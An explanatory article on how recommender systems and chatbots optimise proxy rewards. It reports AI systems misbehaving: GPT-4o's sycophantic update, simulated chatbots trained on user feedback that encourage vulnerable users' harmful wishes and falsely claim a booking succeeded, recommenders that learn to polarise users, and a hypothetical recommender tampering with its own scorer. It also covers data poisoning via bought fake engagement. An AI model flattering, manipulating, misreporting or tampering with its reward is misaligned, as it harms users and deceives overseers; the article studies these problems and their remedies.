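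But moreish videos may also be more enjoyable. If moreishness raises the value of each video, so that $\bar{v} = 1.5 + 0.4p$, Ana's net value peaks at 6 when $p = 0.5$. Visits are longest at about $p = 0.9$, where her net value is again zero. So some optimisation for engagement helps her, but too much removes the whole benefit.

The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but it fails because it assumes that longer visits mean happier users. Removing the profit motive would therefore not solve the problem. The model assumes that Ana can judge in advance whether a visit will be worthwhile. Someone who can't, or whose friends are all on the service, may keep visiting even when it leaves them worse off.

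### What it costs Ana to correct the system

Ana could ignore the crash compilations until the service stops recommending them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this would benefit her overall. Suppose a repair film gives her 10 points of benefit and a compilation gives her 8, but compilations hold her attention longer, so a service that maximises engagement tends to recommend them. Each time she refuses a compilation, she gives up 8 points now for a better chance of repair films later.

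If enough other users like compilations, Ana has to refuse them completely to make a difference. She will do this only if she looks ahead over more than

$$\frac{r_{\text{film}}}{r_{\text{film}} - r_{\text{compilation}}} = \frac{10}{10 - 8} = 5$$

recommendations, where $r$ is the benefit of each kind of video. If compilations were worth 9.5 points, she would have to look 20 recommendations ahead. Less foresighted users watch what the service prefers, and their behaviour then confirms that preference.

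A button for showing disinterest can make this easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. The nuisance helps because people who like compilations have no reason to put up with it. If Ana loses 1 point by pressing the button and compilations hold her for twice as long as repair films, the required horizon falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. This theoretical result assumes that the service knows how users behave and responds perfectly to their signals.

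### Twitter's engagement ranking

The best field evidence on the gap between what people choose and what they say they want comes from *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The figures here are from the 2023 preprint. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users answered questions about all the tweets, in random order. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

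| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets to the newest ones overall, but liked the engagement-ranked political tweets less than the newest political tweets. Because both sets reflect whom people chose to follow, those choices alone don't explain the extra anger. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the ranking amplified emotional and toxic tweets.

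Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the about twenty they had rated. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed, and it made people happier. However, nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side. The feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore leave them hearing less from people they disagree with.

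That drawback may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed had much less hostility towards the other side and did not show people more tweets from their own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from the other side that readers would welcome.

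### Facebook's interactions and ChatGPT's flattery

In 2018, Facebook changed its value formula to favour "meaningful social interactions", giving more weight to comments, reshares and exchanges between friends. The company wanted people to have worthwhile contact, but angry arguments also produce many comments. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, according to internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. Political parties in Europe had also told the company that the change was pushing them towards more negative posts.

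A leaked Facebook analysis from 2019 similarly found that low-quality posts had higher predicted engagement. This evidence is weaker if the analysis covered only posts that people had seen. Dull, low-quality posts rarely reach anyone's feed, so the low-quality posts people see are mostly engaging, even if quality and engagement are unrelated among all posts.

OpenAI had a similar problem with a chatbot. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT‑4o, a model that ChatGPT used, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

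The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported that OpenAI called such ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but said that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. An invented example shows how this can happen. Ana asks whether she can replace her blood pressure tablets with hibiscus tea. The main reward model gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while users would give a thumbs-up to 50 percent of honest answers and 90 percent of flattering ones. If a thumbs-up adds 0.5 to the reward, the honest answer earns more on average (1.15 to 1.05), but if it adds 1, the flattering answer does (1.5 to 1.4).

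OpenAI's tests before release had not caught the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, published by DeepLearning.AI, some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but the company launched it because it did well with users in A/B tests. An A/B test is weak protection if it measures the same immediate approval that training has already optimised.

### The case for using proxies anyway

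Proxies can still be useful to a service. In the first example, choosing by a proxy that was half error still captured about 70 percent of the available value. Ranking by real engagement signals often brings people back more than a chronological feed does, and the users in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall.

The alternatives to engagement are proxies too. A chronological feed uses recency in place of value. Survey answers reflect how people want to see themselves, and the feed built from stated preferences introduced its own bias. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the values expressed in 715 Americans' feeds with the values those people said they held, and attributes the misalignment to tensions within engagement itself. People's engagement partly reflects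 values they do hold, which is a reason to look for a better combination of signals.

The evidence of harm also depends on which outcome is measured. Engagement ranking clearly changed what people saw on Twitter, and it had a small effect on how they felt right after reading. Lasting effects are harder to find. Researchers found no significant change in hostility between political camps in Meta's 2020 test of chronological feeds, but Piccardi and colleagues found a small change in their experiments on X.

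These results are compatible because the two studies changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts, whereas Meta's chronological feeds contained more political content than the ranked ones, 15 percent more on Facebook and 5 percent more on Instagram. Neither study could measure how ranking changes what people post, nor could Facebook's survey on well-being.

Average effects can also hide rare, severe harms, just as a random sample of recommendations can miss rare errors.

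## Can the reward be manipulated?

Some errors in a proxy are accidents, such as when Ana falls asleep with the television on. But anyone who gains from a high score has a reason to cause errors. Outsiders can feed the computation false data, and creators can design their videos to score well. The recommender may also learn to change the users whose reactions supply its reward, even if nobody intended that.

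### Fake accounts and bought engagement

*Data poisoning* means deliberately corrupting the data that a system learns from. Hoang expects many people to try it on influential recommender systems because they have so much to gain.

Fake engagement is easy to buy. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) describe a test in which the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence published 126 non-political posts on seven platforms in late 2025 and bought comments, likes, shares and views for them. The researchers traced this engagement to 30,011 fake accounts. In a related test on advertisements, €121 bought 17,442 comments, or about 0.7 cents each.

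| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) |

In one test, VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place. If a platform's logs also keep this engagement, its models continue to learn from deleted accounts. However, a platform may display a fake like but exclude it from training, so the test doesn't show how much of this engagement affected recommendations.

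Fake accounts can also push a post down by reporting it. With X's August 2026 weights, the photograph of a restored bicycle scored 0.06 for Ana, and a report had a weight of −234. If false reports raised the predicted chance that Ana would report the photograph by one in 3,900, the score would fall to zero.

### Limiting the effect of false ratings

*Robust aggregation* means combining data so that a small share of false entries can't change the result much. The median is a simple example. Suppose 90 honest people rate the hibiscus tea video on a scale from 0 to 100. Twenty give it 0, fifty give it 10 and twenty give it 20, so the mean and the median are both 10. Somebody who sells the tea then adds ten fake ratings of 100. The mean rises to

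$$\frac{90 \times 10 + 10 \times 100}{100} = 19,$$

but the median stays at 10. The seller would need 51 fake ratings to raise the median to 20, and 91 to raise it to 100.

That is a strong defence only if accounts are hard to get. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found fake YouTube accounts on sale for an average of 6.7 cents each, so 91 of them would cost about €6.

Honest people with unusual views also have little effect on the median. Suppose ten cyclists with arthritis rate a repair film 100 because it is the only one that shows a method they can manage, while everybody else rates it about 10. These ten ratings affect the median as little as the tea seller's do.

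X uses a more elaborate method for Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes correcting misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, explain how the software decides which notes to publish. It models the rating that person $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n,$$

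where $\mu$ (mu) is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is this person's own generosity, $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the biases of the person and the note. The basic rule is to publish a note if $i_n$ is above 0.4 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.2 and the raters are of average generosity, so $i_u$ is 0. An unbiased note with a helpfulness of 0.5 gets 0.7 from everybody. A note with a helpfulness of 0.2 and a bias of 0.6 also gets 0.7 from people with a bias of 0.5, but only 0.1 from people with a bias of −0.5. The software attributes much of the first group's approval to shared bias, so it doesn't publish the second note. This makes it harder for one political side to get a note published on its own, but it also blocks accurate notes that only one side accepts.

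Truong and colleagues simulated 10,750 people rating 20,000 notes and ran X's published code on the ratings. Even when all the simulated raters were honest, the software failed to publish over 40 percent of the helpful notes. In a smaller simulation where everybody rated every note, it missed only 1.3 percent, so a shortage of ratings probably explains much of the loss.

The software also removes raters who often disagree with its decisions. In the simulation, this filter failed once about 12 percent of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating. By then they had shifted the consensus so far that they no longer stood out, and the software published only unhelpful notes. The real threshold may differ, because the simulated ratings followed the same model the software uses.

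### Creators who work to the formula

Creators can manipulate the reward without fake accounts by making whatever the formula rewards, such as posts designed to draw replies. European political parties' complaints about Facebook's 2018 formula suggest that politicians adapt too, but the parties had a stake in the formula, and their complaints don't measure how much their posts changed.

Truong and colleagues report that authors whose Community Notes never appear are less likely to keep writing them. The share of authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63 percent in early 2023 to 44 percent in late 2024, though some may have stopped for other reasons. A scoring rule that discourages some authors can change what is available to recommend, even if nobody tries to exploit the rule.

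A reward model fitted to old videos can misjudge new ones once creators adapt. Suppose a service has 1,000 how-to videos, 100 of them with a list of chapters. Viewers were satisfied with 80 of those 100, but with only 360 of the other 900. The model learns to predict that viewers will be satisfied with 80 percent of videos that have chapters and 40 percent of those that don't.

Creators notice that videos with chapters rank higher, so they add chapters to 400 videos and change nothing else. If chapters don't affect satisfaction, viewers will be satisfied with 160 of these videos. The service now has 500 videos with chapters, and viewers are satisfied with 240 of them, or 48 percent, but the model still predicts 80 percent.

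The model was accurate for the old videos because careful creators happened to add chapters. Once everybody added them, chapters were no longer evidence of care. New survey answers would correct the estimate, but creators could then copy some other feature. If chapters themselves helped viewers find the step they needed, copying them would improve the videos. A formula is therefore harder to exploit when it rewards features that creators can't easily add without making a better video.

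### Changing users to earn more reward

A recommender that maximises reward over many steps can also increase its reward by changing what Ana likes. If people with strong, narrow tastes click more reliably, narrowing her tastes now will bring more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, say that a recommender exploits *user tampering* if it sometimes chooses differently than it would have learned to in a world where recommendations didn't affect people's preferences.

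This definition is broad enough to include showing Ana a short touring documentary because it might help her enjoy longer ones. She may welcome that change, and a change can meet the definition without being harmful.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on simulated users. Their recommender gave each user 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources, and its reward was based on clicks. One left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking any other. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan, so each right-wing article made this user more likely to click left-wing ones later, up to a limit of 75 percent.

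Showing only left-wing articles would produce 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing articles were enough to reach the limit (an invented number), showing those first would produce 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks.

The recommender learned a strategy of this kind. It used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to find out which side a user was on. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles for the second quarter, and mainly left-wing articles after that. It did the reverse for right-wing users. Centrists, whose preferences it couldn't change, mostly got what they already liked.

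A much simpler policy earned about as much reward. It recommended sources at random for the first third of the time and then stayed with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly led to the polarising strategy when a safer one was available. But the comparison suggests that a company might be able to avoid user tampering without losing much reward. The simulation shows what a recommender could learn if people react as it assumes, but it doesn't test whether they do.

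A recommender can also change people's tastes without any incentive to do so. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a mathematical model in which the recommender assumes tastes are fixed, but users gradually come to prefer what it shows them. The more the recommender relies on what has already worked instead of trying other items, the more it can polarise users. The paper also cites Nguyen and colleagues (2014), who found that a real film recommender gave people a narrower set of suggestions over time. The people who followed those suggestions had a positive experience, so narrowing alone doesn't show harm.

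### Penalising changes in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking for such changes before a recommender goes live. They train a model on old logs to predict how people's preferences would develop under the new recommender. They then compare the result with two reference points, the preferences people started with and those they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. With equal weights, the reward for each choice is

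$$R = r(u_{\text{now}}) + r(u_{\text{start}}) + r(u_{\text{random}}),$$

where $r(u)$ is the value of the chosen item to somebody with preferences $u$. If months of crash compilations have given Ana a taste for them, the first term may be high. The second will be low if she would have disliked them when she joined.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. The table compares two recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to plan ahead.

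| Value of the chosen items according to | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The higher total is unsurprising, since the second recommender was trained to maximise it. The table also shows that the higher total came with a 30 percent loss of engagement, which a company might not accept.

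These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which would be risky with real people. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained them on a model learned from logs, the penalty still raised the total, from 3.36 to 15.52. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it estimated the total without the penalty at 7.17, more than twice the true value.

The method also penalises changes that people welcome. If Ana comes to love touring documentaries, the method would mark them down based on her starting preferences. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders cause unwanted changes in practice. The simulations described here can't measure that, because their designers decided how users would react.

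### Chatbots that single out vulnerable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a small group gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged their harmful wishes, such as using drugs. Even when this group was only 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

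Such behaviour is easy to miss. If one conversation in fifty is harmful, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing no harmful ones. This chatbot also scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding examples of safe behaviour had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. Using a language-model judge to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but backfired when the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that failed. The chatbot trained without the judge learned to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded, while the one trained with it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

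Some evidence comes from real people. A 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people who evaluate their answers to factual and programming questions. The ChatGPT update of April 2025 shows that a live system can become more flattering after training that includes users' ratings, but it is not evidence that the system singled out the users it could influence most easily.

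### Tampering with the scorer

In all these cases, the program that computes the reward works as its designers wrote it. The polarising recommender earned its points from real clicks by the simulated users. In *reward function tampering*, by contrast, the learning system changes the computation itself. For example, a recommender with access to its own code might raise the value of a like from 0.5 to 500, which would increase its reward even if Ana's behaviour stayed the same.

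METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a security test seemed mainly to be trying to understand how they were scored.

Engineers can make tampering with the scorer harder by keeping its code and settings out of the system's reach. They can't do the same with Ana's preferences, because every recommendation may affect them. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that several remedies for reward function tampering don't work against user tampering. Those remedies work only if the hidden quantity they protect, which here would be Ana's preferences, has no effect on what the system observes next. A recommender can't meet that condition because it has to record her responses to earlier recommendations, which depend on her preferences. Engineers might still be able to model Ana's preferences at the start and reward the recommender for what that model predicts she would like,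 instead of what she clicks. The recommender would then get no extra reward for changing her preferences. But it would keep recommending bicycle repair even if she became interested in politics on her own.

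## How can a computed reward be checked and corrected?

Denying a recommender access to the scorer's code prevents tampering, but it doesn't show whether the reward is right. The quickest way to check that takes a day or two of people's judgements, and the slowest takes months.

### Fresh judgements

Engineers can first compare the reward model's predictions with human judgements it was not trained on. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, people approve of about 80 percent of the items it gives an 80 percent chance of approval. In the earlier example, the model still predicted 80 percent satisfaction after creators copied the chapter lists, but the true figure was 48 percent. With 400 new answers about those videos, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the 32-point gap would be obvious.

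Part of the sample should come from the items that the system chooses to show. The items a model scores highest include many that it overrates, so its scores can be right on average across the catalogue and still too high for the items shown. Engineers also need new judgements to learn how good a model is after they have used the old ones to choose it. If they compare a hundred models on the same 400 answers and keep the best, luck probably raised its score.

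A calibrated model can still be useless for choosing between videos. If people approve of 62 percent of videos, a model that predicts a 62 percent chance of approval for every video is perfectly calibrated, but it gives them all the same score. Collecting more answers also won't reveal a fault in the question. If Ana says she is glad she watched videos that she regrets a month later, a model that accurately predicts her answers will rate those videos too highly.

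### Small groups and rare harms

Suppose 2 percent of users watch in a less common language, and the model predicts 70 percent approval for everyone. The true figure is 71 percent for the majority and 30 percent for the minority. Overall approval is then 70.2 percent, so the model appears very accurate. If the engineers have 10,000 answers, about 200 come from the minority, which is enough to estimate that group's approval to within about six points, but only if they analyze it separately.

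Checking many groups requires more answers. Measuring each of a hundred groups to within five points takes about 38,000 answers, and about five groups will seem to have a problem by chance alone. Engineers also have to think of the right groups to check. At Pinterest, the early penalty for abandoned images looked successful until longer measurement showed that less frequent users were coming back less often.

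Average approval is almost no help in finding rare harms. For example, Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot gave most of its simulated users sound advice. Reviewers have to look for rare harms deliberately, by sampling risky items more heavily or by running the system on invented at-risk users. Both methods work best for harms someone has anticipated.

### What an A/B test measures

An A/B test shows how a change affects people's behaviour, which a comparison of predictions and answers can't do. But the result depends on what the engineers measure. If the proxy $M$ is the sum of true value $G$ and error $\xi$, as in the example of the thousand videos, then

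$$\text{effect on } M = \text{effect on } G + \text{effect on } \xi.$$

Suppose a test finds that autoplay adds three minutes to the average person's daily watch time. People may be enjoying three more minutes, or they may be enjoying one minute less while televisions play for four more minutes to people who are asleep. The test result is the same in both cases, and a larger test only estimates the total more precisely. If the engineers also trained the recommender on watch time, a good result shows that training worked, but it doesn't show that watch time was a good reward. To find the error, they need an outcome that the error doesn't affect in the same way, such as survey answers or whether people return after two months.

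Most tests end too early to measure a change's long-term effect. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve, a two-week test measures just over a quarter of it. Short tests also include too many heavy users and miss people who don't open the app during the test.

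A test can also be biased against a new recommender. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, point out that companies evaluate new models on data shaped by the existing system, or in only a small group of users. If the old system rarely showed touring documentaries, for example, a new model that favours them has little data for learning which ones are good. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) describes how a new algorithm also changes which users stay and which leave, which biases test results as a measure of long-term performance until arrivals and departures balance again.

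### Groups kept on the old system

A company can detect slower effects by keeping a randomly chosen *holdout group* on the old system for months while everyone else gets the new features. According to Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?*, a web page for its experimentation product, such groups have revealed features that looked good in separate tests but had a negative effect in combination. Suppose ten features each raised engagement by 0.5 percent in separate tests, for an expected total of about 5 percent. If the holdout group is only 1 percent behind, the engineers know that most of the expected gain is missing, but not which features are responsible.

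Long experiments have shown that some product changes have different effects over time than they do at first. When Facebook began to send only relevant notifications, people at first spent less time on the service, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised daily users by 7 percent at first and by 2.5 percent in the long run. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people worked harder at refining their queries, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A reward based on the number of queries could have scored that extra work as success.

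Holdouts are expensive because engineers have to maintain the old system, and some users miss improvements. The experiments that run for a long time may also not be typical, since teams tend to stop tests early when the results are very good or very bad. Sigerson and colleagues still conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are valuable. But a holdout that measures only retention has the same weakness as a retention reward, so the company would also need to survey both groups.

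### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Few companies can wait a year for results before every decision, so they use finished tests to choose a proxy for later ones. They want a proxy whose change in a test predicts the change in the long-term outcome. A proxy that is correlated with the outcome across users may not predict that change.

Suppose that, across a video service's users, being active 60 days later correlates 0.5 with watch time but only 0.2 with saving videos. The service has also run five long tests. All these numbers are invented.

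| Change tested | Watch time | Saves | 60-day return, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic playing of the next episode | +5% | −1% | −0.2 |
| More sensational thumbnails | +1% | 0% | −0.1 |
| New page layout | +2% | +2% | 0.0 |
| Fewer crash compilations | −1% | +1% | +0.1 |
| More how-to films | +3% | +3% | +0.2 |

Across the five tests, the correlation with return is −0.42 for watch time and 0.90 for saves. Watch time looks like the better measure when users are compared, probably because they differ in how much free time they have. The comparison of tests is the better guide because the engineers want to know what happens when they change the system. Five tests are far too few to be sure, though, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.90 correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.99.

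Comparisons of tests can mislead too. If the group with the new system happens to contain more people with free time, its watch time and its return rate will both look higher, even if the change did nothing. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that the measured relationship is a sum:

$$\text{Cov}(\text{measured effects}) = \text{Cov}(\text{true effects}) + \text{Cov}(\text{chance errors}).$$

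Larger tests shrink the last term, but adding more tests of the same size doesn't. Engineers can also split each test's users at random and measure the proxy in one half and the late outcome in the other, which makes the chance errors in the two measurements independent.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, estimate the chance errors from the variation within each test and remove them. They then rate a proxy by how well its measured effect should track the true late effect:

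$$\text{quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise}/\text{signal}}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the late outcome. The signal is the variance across tests of the true effects on the proxy, and the noise is the variance of the chance error in a single test.

Suppose that in a test with a million users, clicks have a $\rho$ of 0.5 and equal noise and signal, while saves have a $\rho$ of 0.9 but eight times as much noise as signal. Clicks are slightly better, with a quality of 0.35 compared with 0.30 for saves. With ten million users, the noise falls to a tenth, and saves are better, with a quality of 0.67 compared with 0.48 for clicks. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports a similar conflict in real data, where the proxies that respond most readily in short tests are worse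 at detecting changes in the long-term outcome.

Tripuraneni and colleagues combined three proxies for a large recommender, with weights that depend on the size of the test, and evaluated the method on 307 past A/B tests. The combination had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method of combining the proxies and 0.258 for the best single proxy. If effects follow bell curves centred on zero, the measured proxy and the true late effect would have the same sign about 60 percent of the time with the new method and 59 percent with the earlier one. The sign of a single result is therefore still weak evidence.

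Removing the chance errors can also make the choice worse. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the fashion retailer Zalando. In a simulation based on them, an uncorrected ranking put two proxies in the right order 82 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the most aggressive correction. At Zalando, the proxies with the most shared error also tended to track the late outcome best, so subtracting the error brought the candidates' scores closer together without reducing the uncertainty that comes from having few experiments. When Provenzano set the shared error to zero, the uncorrected ranking fell to 60 percent and nearly all the corrections did better. Bibaut and colleagues had the opposite pattern in mind, in which clickbait, for instance, can raise clicks and lower purchases even though people who click more usually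 buy more.

Netflix judged its proxies by the decisions they would have led to. For each of 123 past tests, *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* picked the winning version using some of the users and measured its benefit on the others. This split keeps the luck that helped a version win from also inflating its measured benefit. At Zalando, deciding and measuring on the same customers more than doubled the apparent benefit of the uncorrected method. Netflix estimated that a rule using a new proxy would have increased its total gains in the late outcome by 33 percent. The evidence is suggestive, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, but the rule was easy to introduce and Netflix adopted it.

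### Correcting the reward

Combining several proxies helps if they have different errors. It does little if crash compilations raise all of them. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, adds the late outcome itself in cases where a test measures it but is usually too small to detect an effect. A subscription service, for example, knows who has cancelled by the end of a test. If $\hat{P}$ is the measured effect on the proxy and $\hat{Y}$ the measured effect on cancellations (reversed, so that higher is better), the service decides by

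$$a\hat{P} + (1-a)\hat{Y}.$$

The best $a$ falls as the test includes more users. Chou's formula, with the values from one of his simulations, gives the proxy about 93 percent of the weight when each group has 1,000 users and about 21 percent when each has 10,000. The exact shares depend on the units of measurement.

For harms, a limit can be safer than a negative weight. Suppose a change brings two million more likes a day and 4,000 more reports. With X's August 2026 weights, the likes add 1,000,000 points and the reports subtract 936,000, so the change looks worthwhile. But if there were 100,000 reports a day before the change, a rule limiting the rise in reports to 1 percent would block it, however many likes it brought. The YouTube agents that Wang and colleagues describe are similarly instructed to let one unnamed metric rise by at most 1 percent. The test has to be large enough to detect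 a breach. If reports rise by 0.5 percent with a margin of error of three percentage points, the true rise could be 3.5 percent, so a cautious company would require the whole confidence interval to be below the limit.

Engineers can also leave a score unchanged when the model is unsure, as Bakhshi and colleagues do between their two thresholds. This rule would not change the ranking of a new creator the service knows little about, whereas Hoang's penalty for uncertainty would lower it. But the rule also loses any help an uncertain prediction could have provided.

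Smaller changes to the policy reduce the risk of over-optimisation. In the invented example illustrating Gao and colleagues' formula, the true gain peaks at 1.36, at a distance of $d = 2.7$ from the original policy. At a distance of 1, the gain is 1, about three quarters of the maximum. Engineers could stop there, collect fresh judgements of the new policy's choices, and refit the reward model before going further. This is slower, and a policy that has barely changed may need a very large A/B test to show any effect.

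Proxies need refitting because they go out of date. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a company whose past tests show that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but it would then stop predicting day-60 activity. New logs alone won't fix this, since they would contain plenty of activity on day 7. The company needs new long experiments that test the kinds of changes it is making.

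Ana can correct some errors herself if the service lets her. Suppose she presses "not interested" on several crash videos, and X's model raises its estimate of the chance that she will do so again from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. With the August weight of −43, the next crash video's score falls by 0.086 points, more than the entire score of the restored bicycle photograph. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed Twitter's large weight on negative feedback for this reason, but thought that more explicit and intuitive controls would be far better. With such a control, Ana could ask for cycling without crashes, a preference she can't express through clicks. A switch to a chronological feed is a cruder control. People return less often when a company assigns them such a feed, but those who choose it may be happier with it.

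### What outsiders can check

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and explain any options users have to change the parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them directly where the recommendations appear. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling. Article 27 doesn't require platforms to disclose numerical weights, so a platform could state that replies matter more than likes without saying whether they count 10 times as much or 27 times as much.

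The European Commission has acted on recommender design, mostly through other parts of the Act. In June 2025 it accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, including some on the transparency of its recommender. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over verification badges, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not over ranking. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to the risks of its recommender, and in February it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design, including its personalised recommendations, broke the law.

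Published code gives outsiders only part of what they need to check a computed reward. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that X's January 2026 release lacked the weights, the training data and the final model. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the institute, argued that any political bias would now lie in what the model had learned, which the code doesn't show. The weights that X published in August let outsiders work out which combinations of reactions the formula scores higher, but not the score of a real post, which also depends on the model's predictions. Narayanan argues that platforms generally can't release such models, or the data needed to train them, without violating users' privacy.

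Even with the complete formula, outsiders couldn't tell what effects it has. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but their reach could have grown by less or more than that, because it depended on how users reacted and what the system learned from them. Outsiders can measure some effects without any code, as Milli and colleagues did by asking people about their own feeds and Piccardi and colleagues did with a browser extension. But they would need X's records of who came back to test whether its reward predicts long-term return. Article 40 of the Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. Such records wouldn't solve the problem of free time unless they also included the results of randomised experiments.
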